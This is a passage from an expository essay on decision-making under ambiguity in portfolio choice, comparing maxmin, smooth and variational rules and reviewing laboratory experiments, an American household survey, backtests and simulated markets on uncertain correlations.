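This is the ordinary mean-variance criterion with A = 1/θ. The worst distribution lowers the assets' means and leaves their correlation unchanged, so an investor who doubts her model more buys less of both assets but keeps the ratio between them the same. The multiplier rule is convenient, but in this form it does not account for doubt about the correlation.

### Is maxmin too pessimistic?

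Critics object that maxmin makes a decision depend on a single prior, even one the decision-maker considers very unlikely. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in a working-paper version of *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, describe a manager who asks several experts for the probability that a venture will succeed. Suppose nine equally credible experts say 90 per cent and a tenth says 40. A maxmin manager who includes all ten opinions treats the venture as having a 40 per cent chance of success, and so prefers a known 45 per cent chance. Under the smooth rule with λ = 10 and equal weights on the experts, the manager would value the venture the same as a known 62 per cent chance.

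A defender can reply that the manager does not have to include the tenth expert, because the set that guides a person's choices can be smaller than the set the evidence allows, as in the theory of Gajdos and colleagues.

This reply works well for the correlation interval, because a small change in its limits changes the portfolio only slightly. It works badly for the manager, because the venture is worth 0.4 with the tenth expert and 0.9 without him, so its value depends on a yes-or-no judgement about one person. A variational rule allows values in between. If the tenth expert's prior carries a penalty of 0.2 and the others carry none, the venture is worth 0.6.

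Klibanoff and colleagues also object that maxmin mixes belief with attitude. An economist may want to know how an employment contract would change if the worker became more averse to ambiguity but neither side's information changed. Enlarging the worker's set of priors does not answer the question, since a larger set could also mean that the worker knows less. If the economist treats the set as information only, everyone in the model must have the same extreme attitude to ambiguity. The smooth rule avoids this problem by representing information with μ and attitude with φ. Gajdos and colleagues offer a different solution within the maxmin tradition.

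To get the smooth rule's advantage, an investor who couldn't settle on one correlation must settle on a complete probability distribution over correlations, as maxmin's defenders rightly stress. If her evidence is too weak for one number, it is not obvious why it should support a whole distribution. Her choice of distribution also affects her portfolio. If she puts most of the probability near 0.7, she shorts the weaker asset, and if she puts it near 0.2, she buys a good deal of that asset.

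Whether choices can reveal μ and φ separately is also debatable. The original theory relies on the decision-maker's preferences between bets on which prior is correct, which may be impossible to settle. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth rule without such bets, from preferences over Anscombe–Aumann acts. They study the case in which the decision-maker believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution. Enough data would reveal a constant correlation, but may not reveal one that drifts unpredictably.

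Pessimism is only a limited objection to the maxmin portfolio with an uncertain correlation, because the investor acts as if the correlation were 0.6, not the highest value in her interval. But compared with the Bayesian portfolio, she still gives up more at a correlation of 0.2 than she gains at 0.7. That is a poor trade if she thinks the two correlations are equally likely, and a reasonable one if she can't say how likely they are and has promised someone a minimum result.

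## Evidence from experiments, households and simulated portfolios

Laboratory experiments and household surveys provide evidence about whether people choose as the maxmin rule predicts, while tests on past returns and simulated markets provide evidence about how well the rule performs. These are separate questions, because people might follow a rule that performs poorly or not follow one that performs well.

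Most of the laboratory evidence comes from experiments with Ellsberg's urns. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets surveyed 39 such experiments and found that, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity-averse. But these experiments test how people respond to doubt about a single probability, not about how two uncertain things are related.

### Bets on two urns

Epstein and Halevy (2017) designed the experiment in *Ambiguous Correlation* around this second kind of doubt. Subjects are told only that there are two urns, each holding two balls, and that each ball is red or black. One ball is drawn from each urn, and subjects can bet on the colour of the ball from one urn or on whether the two drawn balls match in colour.

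Suppose someone would rather bet on "red from urn 1" than on "same colour", and on "black from urn 1" than on "different colours". No single prior fits both choices. Red would have to be likelier than a match and black likelier than a mismatch, but the chances of red and black add up to 1, as do the chances of a match and a mismatch. A set of priors can fit both choices. If the chance of red from either urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the chance of a match is between 0.3 and 0.7, a maxmin chooser values a bet on the colour from one urn at 0.4 and a bet on whether the two colours match at 0.3.

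Epstein and Halevy varied the prizes to separate strict preference from indifference. A subject who chose the single-urn bet when it paid $25 and the other bet paid $26 strictly preferred the single-urn bet. A separate group chose between each bet and a series of sure amounts.

| Choices | Paired bets (129 subjects) | Sure amounts (74 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly favour one urn over two | 19% | 34% |
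| Strictly favour two urns over one | 8% | 24% |
| Strictly ambiguity-averse in Ellsberg's problem | 47% | 41% |

Some people clearly dislike not knowing how two events are related, but they were a minority under both methods, and under the second, nearly as many people had the opposite preference.

The experiment may understate the aversion that matters to an investor. All its bets are ambiguous, so a subject who minds an unknown urn and an unknown relation equally has no reason to prefer either. A closer match to the portfolio problem would use two urns that each hold one red and one black ball, with an unknown link between the draws. The $1 difference in prizes may also have been too large to detect weaker preferences. In the paired bets, another 23 per cent of subjects leaned towards one urn but switched for the extra dollar.

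The results also limit how we can model such people, because someone who dislikes both kinds of ambiguity and favours one urn must doubt that the urns are alike. If she believed that both urns had the same unknown share p of red balls and that the draws were independent, the chance of a match would be p² + (1 − p)², which is never below ½. She would then value "same colour" at ½ or more and, being ambiguity-averse, a bet on red at less than ½, so she could not strictly favour one urn.

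Subjects' dislike of unknown odds poorly predicted their dislike of unknown relations. In the paired bets, 35 subjects made two-urn choices inconsistent with any prior, but only 20 of those 35 also made such choices in Ellsberg's problem.

### Kinks in laboratory portfolios

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, asked each of 154 people to divide a budget among three securities 50 times, at different prices. Each security paid out in only one of three states. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of ⅓, but knew only that the probabilities of the other two added up to ⅔. Buying equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities removed the ambiguity.

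Maxmin predicts that people will buy equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities over a range of prices. For example, a subject who thinks that each ambiguous state has a probability between 0.27 and 0.40 buys equal amounts whenever one security costs between 0.67 and 1.5 times as much as the other. This is portfolio inertia in another setting, and it appears as a kink in her indifference curves. The smooth ambiguity model has no kink, and under it exactly equal holdings should almost never occur when prices vary continuously.

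Ahn and colleagues excluded riskless portfolios and those that left out a security. In 32 per cent of the rest, subjects split their holdings of the two ambiguous securities almost equally, with 45 to 55 per cent in each. They split the other two pairs of securities this evenly in 26 and 28 per cent of portfolios. The bunching near equal holdings favours the kinked model. But it also occurred in pairs where equal holdings did not remove the ambiguity, so much of it may be ordinary pessimism, in which people give extra weight to the worst outcome whether or not they know its probability.

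In the kinked model's estimates for individual subjects, 25 per cent were significantly ambiguity-averse, 10 per cent were ambiguity-seeking, and the remaining 66 per cent made choices statistically consistent with expected utility. When Ahn and colleagues allowed for pessimism separately, the ambiguity-averse share fell to about 10 per cent. Fifty noisy choices may be too few to detect mild aversion, so both estimates of the ambiguity-averse share are probably too low. In an earlier experiment by Halevy, which did not allow for random error, only 28 of 142 subjects appeared neutral to ambiguity.

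No subject behaved as though the worse of the two ambiguous states had their entire combined probability of ⅔. This rules out maxmin only with the widest possible set of priors, although Ahn and colleagues describe it as a rejection of maxmin in general. Their kinked model gives the worse state a probability of ⅔α and the better one ⅔(1 − α). With α = 0.6 these are 0.40 and 0.27, and the subject chooses exactly as a maxmin chooser with the narrower set above would. The most ambiguity-averse tenth of subjects had an α of at least 0.63.

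In *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010) studied the question in a laboratory market, where prices depend on what traders do. Traders who were ambiguity-averse enough refused to hold ambiguous securities, as the theory predicts for a range of prices. Traders' attitudes to ambiguity varied widely.

Another way to separate the models is to offer a coin toss between bets on two unrelated urns. Suppose the chance of red in each urn is either 0.4 or 0.6. A maxmin chooser values a bet on red from either urn at 0.4, and values a coin toss between the two bets the same, because both chances could be 0.4. Under the smooth model the toss is better, because the chances are unlikely to both be 0.4. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) ran an experiment on this principle and found more support for the smooth model among subjects who were sensitive to ambiguity,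 so experiments have not settled whether the kink is real.

It is also unclear whether subjects dislike ambiguity itself. In a typical Ellsberg experiment, someone else knows what is in the urn. Daniel Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed this difference in information but kept the ambiguity, and his subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. This supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that subjects' choices in Ellsberg experiments come from a habit of avoiding better-informed opponents. The habit may still matter for investors, who often trade against people who know more.

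### Ambiguity aversion among American households

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*, put Ellsberg's question to more than 3,000 members of a representative American panel. Respondents chose between a box with 50 purple balls out of 100 and a box with an unknown number of purple balls, and could win $15 if a purple ball came up. The survey then changed the number of purple balls in the known box until the respondent found the two boxes about equally good.

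On the first question, 52 per cent preferred the known box, 38 per cent preferred the unknown one and 10 per cent were indifferent. On average, respondents treated the unknown box like a known 48 per cent chance, but they varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The next table shows how portfolios differ between people who are one standard deviation apart but otherwise similar.

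| Outcome | Average | Difference for the more ambiguity-averse person |
|---|---|---|
| Owns stocks | 23% | −2.0 points |
| Owns stocks, if financial assets are at least $500 | 37% | −3.7 points |
| Share of financial assets in stocks, among stockholders | 51% | −4.0 points |
| Owns foreign stocks, among stockholders | 27% | −8.0 points |
| Owns the employer's stock, among employees | 5% | +1.4 points |
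| Sold stocks in the 2008–09 crisis, among earlier owners | 7% | +4.5 points |

The differences for employees' own-company stock and for the share of assets in stocks are only weakly significant, but all six differences are in the direction that ambiguity aversion predicts. The result for employer stock is also evidence that the question did not merely measure risk aversion. A risk-averse employee should avoid her employer's shares, because she could lose her job and her savings together, so the sign would have been negative.

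Dimmock and colleagues also controlled for wealth, income, education, financial literacy, trust and a separate measure of risk aversion. Ambiguity aversion was slightly more common among people with a college education, so the results are hard to attribute to confusion. Participation costs may keep some people out of the market, but they are a weaker explanation for people with reasonable savings. The link with ambiguity aversion was stronger when the researchers excluded people with almost no savings.

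In the survey's main question, respondents could win only on purple, so someone who simply suspected that the unknown box held more orange balls would look ambiguity-averse. Dimmock and colleagues checked this with another 500 people, half of whom could choose their colour, and found no significant difference between the two groups. About 30 per cent of the survey's respondents also contradicted their earlier answers on one of two check questions. The data are correlational, so they don't show that making someone less averse to ambiguity would lead her to buy stocks.

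### Why households own so few stocks

The median owner of individual stocks in the survey held shares in two companies, and over 86 per cent held fewer than eight. These counts exclude foreign stocks and shares in the person's own employer. They also overstate how concentrated some households' portfolios are, because many people own a few stocks alongside a diversified fund. On average, stockholders had 42 per cent of their equity in individual stocks.

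An uncertain correlation could in principle explain such portfolios, but the size of the effect does not fit well. The maxmin investor in Liu and Zeng's exercise still held about 22 of 100 stocks. If she could also buy a broad fund with a known mean and volatility, it would usually be a better choice than shares in one or two companies.

The survey results don't support a simple link either. Among stockholders, a person one standard deviation more averse to ambiguity had 11.5 percentage points less of her equity in individual stocks, but among those who rated their knowledge of the stock market as very low, the share was 46 points higher. Dimmock and colleagues explain the reversal with a model in which such people find the whole market more ambiguous than a few familiar companies. The explanation is plausible, but 46 points is implausibly large for one standard deviation, and the estimate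 comes from a subgroup of only 319 stockholders.

The survey measured only aversion to unknown odds, so none of this tests aversion to ambiguous correlations. Epstein and Halevy's results suggest that the two could be quite different in the same person.

People may also hold small portfolios for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Some think they can pick winners, and anyone certain that two companies will do well has good reason to concentrate on them. Others may like the small chance of a very large gain, which diversification removes. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (2021), the same four economists found that people who gave too much weight to small probabilities held less diversified portfolios and tended to choose stocks with lottery-like returns. Fixed trading costs may also have discouraged small investors from buying more companies.

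### Portfolios built from past returns

A rule that protects against bad estimates should do better than a plug-in portfolio, for which the investor treats her estimates as the true values. The size of the gain depends on which estimates are bad. When the covariance matrix is known, errors in the estimated means are equivalent, on average, to losing n/(2AT) in riskless return, where n is the number of assets and T is the number of years of data.

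The running example has true excess returns of 10 and 6 per cent, volatilities of 20 per cent, A = 5 and a known correlation of 0.45. With 25 years of data, the average cost is 0.8 percentage points.

| Portfolio | Average value |
|---|---|
| Best portfolio, with the true means | 2.57% |
| A quarter of her wealth in each asset, without using data | 2.19% |
| Plug-in holdings, each cut by a third | 1.93% |
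| Plug-in holdings | 1.77% |
| Plug-in holdings, each cut by 85 per cent | 0.70% |

The two cuts approximate the effect of an ellipsoid around the estimated means at a typical estimate. A radius of 0.2 cuts the holdings by about a third, and the radius for 95 per cent confidence cuts them by about 85 per cent. Moderate caution therefore helps, but using the conventional confidence level loses far more than it saves. Equal weights do better than all the portfolios based on estimates, although this depends on the two assets being fairly similar and the total holding being sensible.

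Tests on real returns broadly agree with this. Garlappi and colleagues ran an out-of-sample test on international stock indices, choosing each portfolio using only earlier data and recording what it earned afterwards. The ambiguity-averse portfolios were more stable and had higher Sharpe ratios than ordinary mean-variance and Bayesian ones. An investor who must hold only risky assets moves towards the lowest-variance portfolio as her doubt about the means grows, so some of the gain may come simply from relying less on estimated means.

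Equal weights are a harder benchmark. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 portfolio models on seven datasets, and none consistently beat an equal split. They estimated that an ordinary mean-variance investor with 25 assets would need about 3,000 months of returns to beat it. More recent work gives robust portfolios only qualified support. *Can robust optimization offer improved portfolio performance?* found them a workable alternative to ordinary portfolios on Indian share indices. In the 2026 test on Chinese shares described earlier, most of the robust portfolio's advantage came from its greater diversification.

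These tests deal mainly with doubt about means or whole distributions. To get an idea of how much doubt about the correlation alone matters, suppose the investor in the running example knows the means and volatilities but estimates the correlation from 60 monthly returns. The table shows her average loss compared with someone who knows the correlation, assuming returns are normal.

| True correlation | Loss if she trusts the sample correlation | Loss if she uses the worst case in a 95% interval |
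|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 points | 0.14 points |
| 0.45 | 0.03 points | 0.06 points |
| 0.6 | 0.03 points | less than 0.01 points |
| 0.7 | 0.04 points | 0.04 points |

The worst-case rule clearly does better only when the true correlation is near the Sharpe quotient of 0.6, but it does limit losses from an unlucky sample. At a true correlation of 0.45, an investor who uses it rarely loses more than 0.07 points, while one who trusts the sample loses more than that about one time in nine. Every figure in the table is small compared with the 0.8 points an investor would lose by estimating the means from 25 years of data, so if her time is limited, she should work on her estimates of the means first.

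### Simulated markets

Ismail and Pham compared investors who follow the continuous-time mean-variance plan for a year with different beliefs about risk. In their first market, one asset has an excess return of 20 per cent and a volatility that varies between 15 and 45 per cent around a long-run level of 30 per cent. The robust investor knows only the limits and plans for 45 per cent. The others each assume a constant volatility. Ismail and Pham simulated the year 500,000 times, then repeated the simulation with a volatility that stays closer to its long-run level.

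| Volatility the investor assumes | Sharpe ratio, unsettled market | Sharpe ratio, calmer market |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (robust) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The robust investor does well in both markets, and an investor who assumes the long-run level does slightly better in the calmer one. The bad results come from assuming too little risk. The investor who assumes 15 per cent puts $8.89 into the asset for every dollar between her wealth and the plan's built-in ceiling, compared with $2.22 for one who assumes 30 per cent and $0.99 for the robust investor. A loss widens that gap, so the investor who assumes 15 per cent buys more of the asset, and her losses compound over a run of bad returns.

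This danger comes largely from the plan. In a single period, the amount invested does not affect the Sharpe ratio. The same is true over a year for an investor with exponential utility, who keeps a constant sum in the asset. If she assumed 15 per cent, she would take far too much risk but have the same Sharpe ratio as everyone else.

In the second market, two assets have Sharpe ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, and their correlation varies between 0 and 0.95 around a long-run level of 0.7. The Sharpe quotient, ⅓, lies inside that range, so the robust investor holds only the stronger asset. Her Sharpe ratio is 2.91, compared with 2.11 for an investor who assumes a correlation of 0.1 and 4.20 for one who assumes 0.7. Her caution greatly lowers her Sharpe ratio here because the weaker asset is an excellent hedge at the true correlation.

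The simulated figures for the other two investors are only approximate. If the correlation stays at 0.7, the Sharpe ratio after one year is exactly

(exp(R) − 1) / √(exp(v) − 1),

where R is the squared Sharpe ratio the investor thinks she can reach and v is the true variance of the portfolio Σ⁻¹m that she computes from her assumed correlation. The formula gives 2.23 for the investor who assumes 0.1 and 4.02 for the one who assumes 0.7, which is the highest any strategy can reach. Ismail and Pham also report 5.68 for an investor who assumes 0.8, where the formula gives about 3.3. Letting the correlation fluctuate around 0.7 can only lower these values. The likely cause of the discrepancy is that rare, enormous losses account for much of the variance, and even 500,000 simulated years contain too few of them.

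A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is also far above what most investors can expect from a stock. The next table applies the formula to the running example, which has Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.3, with the correlation again at 0.7.

| Investor | Sharpe ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 | Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, stronger asset only | 2.91 | 0.53 |
| Assumes a correlation of 0.1 | 2.23 | 0.48 |
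| Assumes a correlation of 0.7 | 4.02 | 0.54 |

With these more ordinary assets, the robust investor does almost as well as one who knows the correlation, and about a tenth better than one who badly underestimates it.
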